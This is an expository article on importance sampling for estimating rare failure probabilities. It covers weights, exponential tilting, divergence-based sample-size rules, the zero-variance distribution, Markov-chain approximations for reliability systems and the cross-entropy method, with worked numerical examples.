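# Zero-variance importance sampling and the problem of weighting samples by an unknown harm

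## Importance sampling and rare failures

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using random draws from another. Physicists used early forms of it in the late 1940s, on problems such as how many particles get through a radiation shield, and it has since spread to engineering, finance and statistics. It helps when most of the average comes from a small region that ordinary draws seldom reach. The simplest example is estimating the probability of a rare failure. If each outcome is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average score is the failure probability, but nearly every ordinary draw scores 0. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) gives the examples of an insurance company becoming insolvent and an electrical grid blacking out. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent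 Importance Sampling Proposals*, study autonomous systems, whose failures are often too rare for direct simulation to be practical.

### What plain simulation costs

Let f be the nominal distribution, the one under which somebody wants to know the probability of failure. Let A be the failure set, meaning all the outcomes that count as failure, and let p be the probability that a draw from f lands in A. Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws N independent outcomes from f and reports the fraction that fail. Each draw is a coin toss with variance p(1 − p), so the fraction has variance p(1 − p)/N. Its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value, is therefore

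√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

Accuracy depends only on the expected number of failures, Np. An error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, and an error of 1% takes about 10,000. For a failure probability of one in a million, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) gives 10^10 as the number of samples needed for a 1% error. At one second per simulated run, that would take over 300 years.

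Small tests do worse than the formula suggests at first sight. If a system fails once in ten thousand runs, a test of 300 runs has a 97% chance of containing no failures, and the estimate is then exactly zero. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to p over many repetitions of the test. PyApprox's tutorial *Importance Sampling for Rare Events* stresses that this doesn't help someone who does the test only once.

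Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation* that the accuracy of plain simulation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the failure set, however jagged. Importance sampling is faster but loses this advantage.

### Weights, and why they remove the bias

The remedy is to draw from a sampling distribution g (many authors call it the proposal) under which failures are common, and then to correct for having done so. The correction is the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x). If g makes some outcome a thousand times as likely as f does, each appearance of that outcome counts for a thousandth. Write I(x) for the function that equals 1 on the failure set and 0 elsewhere. With x₁, …, x_N drawn from g, the reweighted estimator is

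p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

It is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines:

E_g[I(X) w(X)] = ∫ I(x) (f(x)/g(x)) g(x) dx

= ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = p.

The step from the first line to the second cancels g against itself, which works only where g is not zero. The support condition therefore requires g to be positive wherever failure is possible under f. But g can be zero on harmless outcomes, since they contribute nothing to p. If g is zero on part of the failure set, the estimator's average is p minus the probability that f gives to that part. This bias is always downward, and drawing more samples does not reduce it.

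In an exercise in *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*, Lam (2021) asks whether one can estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10 by sampling from a normal centred at 20, a uniform distribution on −20 to 20, or an exponential with mean 1. The normal and the exponential are valid, but the uniform is not, because it never produces a value above 20. The probability it misses is negligible, about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, but a uniform distribution that stopped at 10.1 would be invalid for the same reason and would miss a large part of the probability being estimated.

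Among the choices of g that meet the condition, all are unbiased and they differ only in variance. They can differ enormously. A little algebra gives

Var(p̂) = (1/N) (E_f[I(X) w(X)] − p²),

where the expectation is now under the nominal distribution. The variance is small when the weights are small on the failures that f makes most likely, in other words when g is generous to exactly those failures. It can also be larger than the variance of plain simulation, or infinite. Lam calls the method a double-edged sword for this reason.

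### Exponential tilting, with one example in full

A common recipe for building g starts from f and a score s(x) that rises toward failure. Exponential tilting multiplies f by exp(β s(x)) and renormalises:

g(x) = f(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z(β), with Z(β) = E_f[exp(β s(X))].

The number β is the tilt strength. At β = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as β grows, probability moves toward high scores. Z(β) must be finite, which rules out distributions with heavy tails when the score is x itself. The weight is Z(β) exp(−β s(x)). For many textbook families, the tilted distribution stays in the family. For example, tilting an exponential distribution by x gives an exponential with a different mean, and tilting a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 by x gives a normal with mean β and variance 1.

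The probability that a standard normal variable X exceeds 4, an example that also appears in the lecture notes *Importance sampling II*, is p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation needs (1 − p)/(0.01 p) samples, or about 3.2 million, to estimate p with a relative error of 10%.

Now tilt with s(x) = x and β = 4, so that the draws come from a normal centred at 4. Half of them land in the failure set. The weight is w(x) = exp(8 − 4x). A draw at exactly 4 contributes 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ to the sum, about ten times p; a draw at 5 contributes 6 × 10⁻⁶, about a fifth of p. For the variance one needs the average of I(X) w(X) under f. Completing the square in the exponent turns it into

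E_f[I(X) w(X)] = e¹⁶ · P(X > 8) = 8.89 × 10⁶ × 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹.

Dividing by p² = 1.003 × 10⁻⁹ gives 5.51, and subtracting 1 gives 4.51, the squared relative error of a single draw. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 4.51/0.01, or about 450, samples, a reduction by a factor of 7,000.

The advantage of importance sampling grows as the event gets rarer. Estimating P(X > 10) would take about 10²⁵ samples with plain simulation, but about 1,200 with draws from a normal centred at 10. Lam shows that, in general, the number of samples needed grows exponentially in the square of the threshold with plain simulation, but only polynomially in the threshold with the matched tilt.

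The same calculation works for any tilt strength. The squared relative error of one draw is e^(β²) · P(X > 4 + β)/p² − 1, and this gives the following sample sizes for P(X > 4).

| Tilt strength β (mean of the sampling distribution) | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain simulation) | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 450 |
| 8 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 21 billion |

Tilting the sampling distribution too far is worse than not tilting it at all. About 99% of the failure probability lies between 4 and 5, because the normal density falls steeply. A normal centred at 10 produces a value in that range only about three times in ten million draws, and those few draws have weights of up to 22,000. Every estimator in the table is unbiased.

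Fewer than 450 samples can be enough. Owen lists the option of drawing from an exponential distribution with mean 1/4, shifted to start at 4. The squared relative error of one draw then drops to about 0.01, so a single sample gives a relative error of roughly 10%. This distribution has almost exactly the shape of the normal tail beyond 4, but choosing it requires knowing where the failure set begins and how f behaves there.

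### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The examples suggest that the number of samples importance sampling needs depends on how far g is from an ideal distribution. For failure probabilities, the ideal is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure, f_A(x) = I(x) f(x)/p, called the zero-variance distribution. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate divided by the true value is an average of the ratios f_A(x)/g(x), so this ratio matters more than the weight f(x)/g(x). Two standard measures summarise such a ratio for distributions P and Q.

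The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log ratio under P:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P(X)/Q(X))].

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio under Q:

χ²(P‖Q) = E_Q[(P(X)/Q(X))²] − 1.

Both are zero when P and Q are the same, and both depend on the order of the arguments. The chi-squared divergence from f_A to g equals the squared relative error of one draw. It is 4.51 for the normal centred at 4, and 1/p − 1, or about 31,600, for plain simulation.

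The Kullback–Leibler divergence leads to a different rule. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation. Beh and colleagues calculate that the divergence for plain simulation is −log p, so the rule gives 1/p samples, enough to expect one failure. For the normal centred at 4, it gives about 4 samples. These numbers mark a threshold on a logarithmic scale and should not be used to plan a sample size. Owen calculates that the theorem's guarantee requires 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(KL) samples for 95% confidence.

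The two divergences can also rank sampling distributions differently. Suppose we fit a normal to the failures by matching the mean and variance of X given X > 4. The fitted normal has mean 4.23 and standard deviation 0.22. Among all normals it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from f_A, about 0.38, compared with 1.46 for the normal centred at 4 with variance 1. But its chi-squared divergence is infinite, because it is so narrow that its density falls much faster than f's, and the rare draws far out in the tail have unbounded weights. Beh and colleagues prove both facts for a general high threshold and call the combination puzzling. They conjecture that plain simulation may converge faster once there are enough samples for it to work too.

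In practice nobody knows these divergences beforehand, and the usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be worth as much as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) lies between 1, when one draw has all the weight, and N, when the weights are equal. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, relate it to the chi-squared divergence between the target distribution and the one sampled from: ESS ≈ N/(1 + χ²). Owen estimates how likely a software project of ten dependent tasks with random durations is to run past 70 days. He first multiplied the mean duration of every task by four. From 10,000 draws he got an effective sample size of 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project.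 This gave an effective sample size of about 7,500 from 200,000 draws, and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain simulation.

The formula needs some care because it uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being averaged, as the lecture notes *Importance sampling* point out. In the P(X > 4) example, the raw weights f/g have a chi-squared divergence of e¹⁶ − 1, or nearly nine million. With weights this uneven, 450 draws from the normal centred at 4 are useless for representing the whole standard normal, but they represent its tail about as well as 80 equally weighted draws would. The figure of 80 comes from setting the weights of all non-failures to zero before applying the formula.

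### A means and an end

Whether a set of draws is good therefore depends on the distribution it is supposed to represent, which is called the target distribution. (Some textbooks also use "target" for the nominal distribution f, since the basic method estimates averages under f.) In Sanz-Alonso and Wang's setting, the target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of each parameter value given the data. The sampling distribution is the prior, and the weights are proportional to the likelihood of the data.

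The sampling distribution is a means of estimating quantities under the target distribution. If it is badly chosen but meets the support condition, the weights correct for it, though the estimate needs more samples or has a wider error bar. The weights cannot correct a mistake in the target, because they are computed from it. In the Bayesian case, a prior that matches the posterior poorly requires more samples. If the likelihood is wrong, more samples make the estimate converge to the wrong posterior.

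Suppose the target in the normal example is P(X > 4). If an error of 0.1 moves the centre of the sampling distribution from 4 to 3.9, the required sample size rises from about 450 to about 460, but the estimate still converges to the right value. If the same error moves the failure threshold from 4 to 3.9, the estimate converges to 4.81 × 10⁻⁵, which is 52% too high, and more samples won't correct it. An estimated harm score that helps define which hypotheses a sampler should produce plays the same role as the threshold in this example.

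Whether a distribution serves as the target or the sampling distribution depends on what else is known. Someone who drew samples from the tail above 3.9, and then learned that the threshold should have been 4, can treat the mistaken target as a sampling distribution and give zero weight to every sample below 4. If the mistaken threshold had been 4.1, there would be no samples between 4 and 4.1, a region that holds 35% of the failure probability, and reweighting could not recover it.

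## The zero-variance distribution and what it requires you to know

The reweighted estimator averages the terms I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), and its error comes entirely from differences between those terms. Only one sampling distribution g makes every term the same, and with that distribution one draw would be enough.

### Deriving the distribution

Suppose that I(x) f(x)/g(x) equals the same constant c for every outcome that g can produce. The terms average to p, so c cannot be zero, and g must never produce a harmless outcome. On the failure set, g(x) = f(x)/c. Since g has to integrate to 1, and f integrates to p over the failure set, c must equal p. This gives

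g*(x) = I(x) f(x)/p.

The zero-variance distribution, commonly called g*, is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure, the same distribution as f_A above. Any draw x from g* is a failure, so its term in the estimate is f(x) divided by f(x)/p, which is p. Every run therefore returns the exact answer. In the P(X > 4) example, g* is the normal density set to zero below 4 and multiplied by about 31,600 elsewhere.

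Sandmann (2005), in *Importance Sampling in Markovian Settings*, points out that part of this result is usable without knowing p. Under g* all failures have equal weights, so if the weights differ, the sampling distribution g is not g*. Equal weights don't prove that g is g*, because g may also sample harmless outcomes.

The same argument covers averages of any non-negative quantity H(x), such as a financial loss or a number of injuries. Write m for the average of H under f. Then

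g*(x) = H(x) f(x)/m,

and each draw contributes H(x) f(x)/g*(x) = m. L'Ecuyer (2011), in *Approximate Zero-Variance Simulation in Rare Event Settings*, notes that x can be a number, a vector or the whole history of a random process. Suppose an activity causes no loss in 90% of cases, a loss of 1 in 9%, and a loss of 100 in 1%. The average loss is 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. The zero-variance distribution draws the small loss with probability 0.09/1.09, or 8%, and the large one with probability 1/1.09, or 92%. A small loss then contributes 1 × 0.09/0.0826 = 1.09, and a large one contributes 100 × 0.01/0.917 = 1.09.

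If H takes both positive and negative values, no single distribution gives zero variance. The best choice is proportional to |H(x)| f(x), and its variance per draw is (E_f|H|)² − (E_f H)². For a quantity that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, this variance is 1, no better than plain simulation. Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2011), in *An Importance Sampling Method Based on a One-Step Look-Ahead Density*, mention the standard remedy, which is to split H into its positive and negative parts and estimate each separately.

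### What is circular and what is only hard

Evaluating g* requires the constant p, which is the quantity being estimated, but drawing samples from g* does not. The common objection that g* is useless because writing it down requires the answer therefore applies only to evaluating it. The formula also seems to require knowledge of the failure set and a way to draw samples, and these three requirements raise different problems.

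Using g* is circular because its normalising constant is p, the probability to be estimated. Anyone who can compute the normalised density g*(x) at one known failure x can also compute p = f(x)/g*(x), which leaves nothing to estimate. Sadowsky (1996), in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, framed this as an objection about computation. The total computation in a simulation is the number of samples multiplied by the computation each one takes, including computing its weight. The zero-variance distribution reduces the number of samples to 1, but the weight of that sample is p itself, so computing it means evaluating p directly. People turn to simulation because that evaluation takes too much computation. The objection rules out the exact g* as a practical sampling distribution, but it is much weaker against approximations of g*, because the weights correct for their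 errors.

Requiring knowledge of the failure set is not circular, and plain simulation requires it too. Both methods need a test that determines whether a given outcome is a failure, but this test may not reveal where the failures are. For example, someone can run a crash simulation on any given set of road conditions without being able to list the conditions that cause crashes. A map of the failure set is necessary only for writing down a good g by hand, such as the exponential distribution shifted to start at 4. If the test is missing or too slow, using an approximate test creates a separate problem because it changes the probability being estimated.

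Drawing from g* is hard, but it doesn't require knowing p. The simplest method is to simulate from f and keep only the failures, which are exact draws from g*. But each draw takes 1/p runs on average, the same as in plain simulation.

Markov chain Monte Carlo does better by moving from one failure to another. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm starts at a known failure x and proposes a nearby outcome y. If a proposal from x to y is as likely as one from y to x, it accepts y with probability

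min(1, g*(y)/g*(x)) = min(1, I(y) f(y)/f(x)),

and otherwise stays at x. The constant p appears in both g*(y) and g*(x) and cancels. In the P(X > 4) example, suppose the chain is at 4.2. It always rejects a proposal of 3.9, which is not a failure, and accepts a proposal of 4.5 with probability exp((4.2² − 4.5²)/2), or 27%. In the long run the chain visits outcomes with the frequencies that g* gives them. It needs a failure to start from, a test at each proposed point, and ratios of f. It also has to move through the whole failure set in a reasonable time, which can be very hard if the set is in several pieces.

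These draws show how the failures are distributed, but they don't give p, because computing their weights requires the normalised density of g*, which the algorithm doesn't produce. One way to estimate p is to estimate that density at a single failure x and divide f(x) by the result. Botev and colleagues describe a method of this kind, due to Chib, and note that it is biased and can be very noisy.

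Their own method has two stages. First they run a Markov chain and keep m of the states it visits. Then they build a sampling distribution by picking one of these states at random and taking one more step of the chain from it. If κ(y | x) is the density of a step from x to y, the new distribution has density

ĝ(y) = (1/m) Σ κ(y | xⱼ).

The density ĝ from the first stage is close to g* if that stage went well, and it is explicit, so the weights f/ĝ can be computed. The final estimate is unbiased however badly the first stage went, as long as ĝ meets the support condition. If it might not, one can mix in some draws from f.

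Botev and colleagues tried this on a five-link network with random link lengths, estimating the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. With 10,000 draws the relative error was 0.015%, against 0.43% for plain simulation, a variance about 811 times smaller (not counting the difference in computing time). They then estimated the probability that two given nodes are disconnected in a dodecahedral network with 20 nodes and 30 links, where each link fails independently with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻³ the estimate was 1.98 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 1.0%, and for ε = 10⁻⁷ it was 1.98 × 10⁻²¹ with a relative error of 1.2%. They used 20 states from the first stage and 10,000 draws in the second. These results show that a sampler can get close to g* without knowing p. The hard part of this method is building a chain that explores the failures quickly and has an explicit step density.

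### The price of an imperfect approximation

The relative variance, or squared relative error, of one draw is the chi-squared divergence of g* from g, because each term of the estimator, divided by p, equals g*(X)/g(X). The divergence is the variance of that ratio under g. With N draws, the relative variance is χ²(g*‖g)/N. The same holds for a general non-negative H, with m in place of p.

It helps to split the divergence into two parts. Let q be the probability that a draw from g is a failure, and let g_A be g conditioned on failure. Then

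1 + χ²(g*‖g) = (1/q) (1 + χ²(g*‖g_A)).

The factor 1/q comes from drawing harmless outcomes, and the other factor from drawing failures in the wrong proportions. For the normal centred at 4, the left side is 5.51 and half the draws are failures, so the factors are 2 and 2.76. Even when most draws are harmless, the required sample size can be fairly small. A sampler that hits the failure set only one time in ten, but in the right proportions, needs 900 draws for a relative error of 10%.

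Sampling failures in the wrong proportions can increase the variance far more, and undersampling a region can be much worse than oversampling it. Suppose a region holds 1% of the failure probability and g samples it 10,000 times too rarely. This region alone adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the relative variance per draw. If g instead put half of all draws there and sampled the other failures in the right proportions, the relative variance would only be about 1. An approximation of g* should therefore err on the side of being too spread out.

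A variance can also be large because of draws so rare that they hardly ever turn up, and then it exaggerates the number of samples needed in practice. Chatterjee and Diaconis criticise the variance for this reason and work with the average absolute error. Write L for KL(g*‖g). Their theorem for rare events says that with N = exp(L + t) samples,

E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log(g*/g) > L + t/2),

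where the probability is also over draws from g*. With only exp(L − t) samples, the probability that p̂ reaches even (1 − δ)p is at most

exp(−t/2) + P(log(g*/g) ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

If log(g*/g) is rarely far from its average L, both bounds become small once t is larger than the typical deviation. Stated precisely, the exp(KL) rule is that the estimate is then accurate when N is well above exp(L) and almost certainly too low when N is well below it.

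The Kullback–Leibler rule and the variance can give very different sample sizes. Chatterjee and Diaconis compare them for coin tosses, where the target is the number of heads from a biased coin and the samples come from another coin. For 100 tosses, a target coin with a 70% chance of heads, and a fair coin for sampling, their formulas give about 3,700 samples by the Kullback–Leibler rule and about 2.8 million by the variance. The first figure is rough because the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, or a factor of about 50 in either direction. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average absolute error can be moderate even when the variance is infinite.

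Beh and colleagues closed the gap between the two bounds for problems that get progressively rarer. They showed that the relative error tends to zero exactly when N becomes much larger than g*(X)/g(X) for nearly all failures X drawn from g*. They also proved that q is at least exp(−L), so a small divergence guarantees frequent failures. The converse is false, and a sampler that often produces failures can still give a bad estimate.

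Their formulas for normal distributions show how the effect of an error grows as failure becomes rarer. Suppose f is a standard normal in many dimensions and failure means going beyond distance α in one particular direction. The sampling distribution is a normal with the same variance, shifted in a slightly wrong direction. An angle of θ between the two directions adds ½ M² sin²θ to L even with the best length of shift, where M is the average distance of failures in the correct direction. With θ = 30°, this multiplies exp(L) by about 9 when α = 4 and by more than 300,000 when α = 10.

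Sums of many independent variables allow a more direct approximation of g*. The usual approach tilts each variable separately, which makes the relative variance grow like √n, where n is the number of variables. But under g* the variables are not independent, because once the early ones are high, the later ones don't have to be. Broniatowski and Caron (2013), in *Towards zero variance estimators for rare event probabilities*, first draw the total from an approximation of its distribution given failure, then draw the variables to fit that total, so nearly every draw is a failure. Sampling the first k variables this way multiplies the number of runs needed by √((n − k)/n) compared with ordinary tilting.

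### Processes that unfold in steps

Many systems fail through a sequence of events, and it is natural to change their probabilities one step at a time. Let p(y′ | y) be the nominal probability of moving from state y to state y′, and suppose that each run ends either in failure or in some safe state. The value function V(y) is the probability of eventual failure from y. It is 1 at failure and 0 at the safe end, and everywhere else it satisfies

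V(y) = Σ p(y′ | y) V(y′),

where the sum is over the possible next states. The zero-variance distribution multiplies each transition probability by the value at the next state and divides by the value at the present one:

p*(y′ | y) = p(y′ | y) V(y′)/V(y).

The equation for V ensures that these probabilities add up to 1. The weight of a step is p/p* = V(y)/V(y′). Multiplying the weights along a path from the starting state y₀ to failure cancels every value in between, and what remains is V(y₀)/1, the failure probability itself. No path can end safely, since moves into the safe state have probability zero. Probabilists call this construction Doob's h-transform. It is the same g* as before, applied to whole paths. (The learned flows in some neural samplers have a similar role to V.)

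Consider a walk on the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 that starts at 1. At each step it moves up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.9. It fails at 3 and is safe at 0. The equations are V(1) = 0.1 V(2) and V(2) = 0.1 + 0.9 V(1), and the solution is

V(1) = 8/728 ≈ 0.011, V(2) = 80/728 ≈ 0.11.

From state 1, the new probability of moving up is 0.1 × 80/8 = 1. From state 2, it is 0.1 × 728/80 = 0.91, and the probability of moving down is 0.9 × 8/80 = 0.09.

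The direct path 1, 2, 3 has nominal probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and sampling probability 1 × 0.91 = 0.91, so its weight is 0.01/0.91 = 8/728. The path 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 has nominal probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 and sampling probability 1 × 0.09 × 1 × 0.91 = 0.0819, so its weight is also 8/728. Each extra loop from 2 to 1 and back multiplies both probabilities by 0.09, so the weight doesn't change.

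Solving these equations makes the simulation unnecessary. Sadowsky's objection applies here in a stronger form, because the sampler requires V at every state it might visit, when the goal is only to find V(1). L'Ecuyer says that exact implementation takes knowledge of the answer "and usually much more". Solving the equations is the better method for a system with a few thousand states, and simulation is useful when there are too many states for that.

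The step-by-step form is also a recipe for approximation. Replace V by some function v that is easy to compute, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p_v(y′ | y) = p(y′ | y) v(y′)/u(y), with u(y) = Σ p(y′ | y) v(y′).

The weight of a step is now u(y)/v(y′). The estimate is unbiased as long as v is positive wherever V is. Only the ratios of v between states matter, so a v equal to a tenth of V everywhere would still give zero variance.

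L'Ecuyer discusses longer versions of the walk, with failure at some state B, and approximates V(y) by (1/9)^(B−y) when the odds are 1 to 9. The resulting sampler swaps the two probabilities, so it moves up with probability 0.9. On the four-state walk, every failing path then has weight 1/81. But 11% of the runs go back to 0 and contribute nothing, so the relative error of one run is 35%, compared with about 950% for plain simulation. Most of the remaining error comes from the value at state 0, where the formula gives 1/729 instead of zero. Correcting that value alone cuts the relative error to 3.5%.

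The recipe extends to quantities that build up along the way, such as repair costs. If each transition has a cost c(y, y′), and V(y) now means the expected total cost still to come, one multiplies p(y′ | y) by (c(y, y′) + V(y′))/V(y). Sandmann shows that the optimal distribution over whole paths is often not a Markov chain for such totals. If the quantity is the number of visits to a rare state within a fixed time, for example, the best next step depends on the number of visits so far. The two results are consistent because Sandmann multiplies the whole total by the weight of the whole path, while the step-by-step estimator multiplies each cost by the weight accumulated up to that point. Awad, Glynn and Rubinstein, in *Zero-Variance Importance Sampling Estimators for Markov Process Expectations*, describe a class of expectations for which a zero-variance sampler can remain a Markov process.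 They regard these estimators as impossible to implement but useful as a guide to design.

Sampling from the zero-variance distribution can produce a simulation that never stops. In a three-state example from L'Ecuyer, the last transition, which ends the run, has zero cost. Its cost plus the value at the end is zero, so the formula gives it zero probability and the run never ends. Adding a small artificial cost to the last transition and subtracting it from the final estimate fixes the problem.

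### Highly reliable systems

In a machine with redundant parts, components fail and get repaired, and the machine goes down only if enough of them are broken at once. Its state is the number of broken components of each type. *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting* (L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, 2008) estimates the probability that such a machine, starting with every component working, goes down before all of them are working again.

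From any state y, V(y) is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that lead to failure before full repair. There may be infinitely many. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin keep only the largest term:

v₀(y) = the probability of the most probable path from y to failure.

A standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable path, with −log p(y′ | y) as the length of each step. On the four-state walk, this path goes straight up, so v₀(1) = 0.01 and v₀(2) = 0.1, both 9% too low. The sampler moves up from state 2 with probability 0.917, compared with the exact 0.91. The direct path has a weight of 0.0109, and each loop raises the weight by 9%. One run has a relative error of 2.8%, and plain simulation would need about 110,000 runs to match it.

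In larger systems v₀ falls further below V as the distance from failure grows, because more and more alternative paths are left out. The first refinement makes a rough estimate of p in preliminary runs, and finds the exponent α for which v₀ at the starting state, raised to the power α, equals that estimate. It then uses v₁(y) = v₀(y)^α at every state. This feeds an estimate of the answer into the sampler, but an error in it affects only the variance. The second refinement, v₂, lets the exponent vary between states:

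α(y) = 1 + (α − 1) log v₀(y)/log v₀(y₀).

The exponent is 1 at failure, where v₀ was already right, and moves to α at the starting state y₀.

L'Ecuyer and Tuffin tested all three on a system with equal numbers of three types of component. The failure rates were ε, 1.5ε and 2ε², the repair rate was 1, and the system went down when any type had fewer than two working units. Here they took v₀ to be the sum over three paths, one for each type failing alone. The table gives the variance of one run, estimated from 2²⁰ (about a million) runs, with its relative error in brackets. They report the relative errors for v₂; the others follow from the variances.

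| Units per type | ε | p | v₀ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ (9.8) | 2.7 × 10⁻³ (20) | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ (0.04) |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ (0.79) | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ (0.61) | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.48) |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ (0.20) | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ (0.20) | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ (0.16) |
| 12 | 0.1 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ (211) | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ (284) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ (64.50) |
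| 12 | 0.001 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ (0.96) | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ (0.78) | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵⁶ (0.78) |

In the last row, the failure probability is 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, far too small to estimate by plain simulation, and v₀ is too low by a factor of 11 at the starting state. Yet the relative error of one run is below 1, so averaging 100 runs would bring it below 10%.

The method does much worse in the fourth row. With 12 units and ε = 0.1, components of the first two types fail about as often as they get repaired, and many roundabout paths lead to failure. No small set of paths dominates the sum, and v₀ is 19 times too low at the start. Even v₂ has a relative error of 64.5 per run, or about 6% over a million runs, though its variance is still about 4,000 times smaller than that of plain simulation.

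The first row is odd. The event is not very rare, but v₁ has about the same variance as plain simulation and v₀ is only four times better, while v₂ is excellent. A few runs with very large weights could produce these figures. In any case, v₁ does not reliably improve on v₀, since it is worse in two of the five rows.

In a second test, on a model of a computer with processors, disk controllers and disks, all three versions worked well. The failure probability was about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the variances were 2.3 × 10⁻¹² for v₀, 1.0 × 10⁻¹² for v₁ and 1.2 × 10⁻¹² for v₂, giving relative errors of 2% to 3% for a single run. The older methods in the comparison did worse on both systems, and some of them missed nearly all of the failure probability on the first.

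L'Ecuyer and Tuffin also proved that if v includes only the most probable path, the relative error of one run stays bounded however small p becomes, as component failures become rarer and the repair rates stay fixed. If v adds up the probabilities of all the dominant paths, meaning those whose probabilities shrink most slowly, the relative error tends to zero, so rarer events are easier to estimate.

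L'Ecuyer reports an example of this on the dodecahedron network. The sampler decides whether each link fails, one link at a time. It approximates the value of each partial outcome by adding the probabilities of a few separate sets of links, each of which would cut the connection if all its links failed. The relative error of one run was 1.2 for ε = 0.1, then 0.17, 0.057 and 0.017 as ε fell by successive factors of ten. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the estimate was 2.0007 × 10⁻¹², which agrees with the figure Botev and colleagues obtained from their Markov chain. Three links meet at each node, and when links rarely fail, almost the only way to lose the connection is for all three to fail at one end or the other, which has probability close to 2ε³. The error falls because the approximation includes exactly these cases.

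*Path-ZVA* (2018) automates the idea. It searches the graph of states for the paths to failure with the fewest rare transitions, and its only input is a description of the model. It can ignore much of the state space, and its relative error provably stays bounded or vanishes. It works best for systems that are dependable mainly because their components are reliable.

All of these methods start from a model with known transition probabilities and from a short list of paths that account for most failures. Without such a list, g* has to be learned from samples, usually in stages.

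## Approaching a rare event in stages

A batch of ordinary draws usually contains no failures, so it cannot be used to learn g*. Adaptive methods therefore start with an easier event. They rank the draws by a score s(x) that should rise toward failure, treat the top few per cent as failures, and build a sampler that produces such scores more often. The top few per cent of the new sampler's draws then define a harder event. After several rounds, the cutoff for the top few per cent reaches γ, the score at which real failure begins.

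### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein introduced the cross-entropy method in 1999. The user first picks a family of distributions g_v that are easy to sample from and to evaluate, such as all normals with variance 1 and mean v. The aim is to find the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from g*:

KL(g*‖g_v) = ∫ g*(x) log g*(x) dx − ∫ g*(x) log g_v(x) dx.

The first integral doesn't depend on v, so the best v maximises the second. Substituting g*(x) = I(x) f(x)/p turns the second integral into

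(1/p) E_f[I(X) log g_v(X)].

The unknown p is now just a positive factor in front, and the same v maximises the expression whatever p is. This is how the method avoids the circularity of g*. The remaining average is one that importance sampling can estimate with draws from any sampler already at hand. If x₁, …, x_N come from the current sampler g_u, and w(x) = f(x)/g_u(x), the new v maximises

Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) log g_v(xᵢ).

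de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, point out the similarity to maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution to data. The differences are that only failures count and that each one counts in proportion to its weight. For many families the solution is a simple formula. An exponential distribution with mean v has log density −log v − x/v, and setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

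v = Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ),

the weighted average of the failures. The same formula gives the mean of a normal. One could choose v to minimise the variance of the estimate instead, but that generally takes numerical optimisation.

If none of the draws is a failure, the formula is zero divided by zero. The full algorithm therefore works through a series of levels:

1. Start with the nominal distribution as the sampler.
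2. Draw N outcomes and compute their scores.
3. Set the level so that a fraction ρ of the draws, usually 1% to 10%, lies above it. If this level is higher than γ, use γ.
4. Refit v with the weighted formula, counting every draw above the level as a failure.
5. If the level is still below γ, return to step 2 with the new sampler.
6. Otherwise, draw a fresh and usually larger sample from the last sampler and compute the reweighted estimate of p.

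The fresh sample in step 6 keeps the estimate unbiased even if the earlier rounds went badly, as long as the last sampler meets the support condition.

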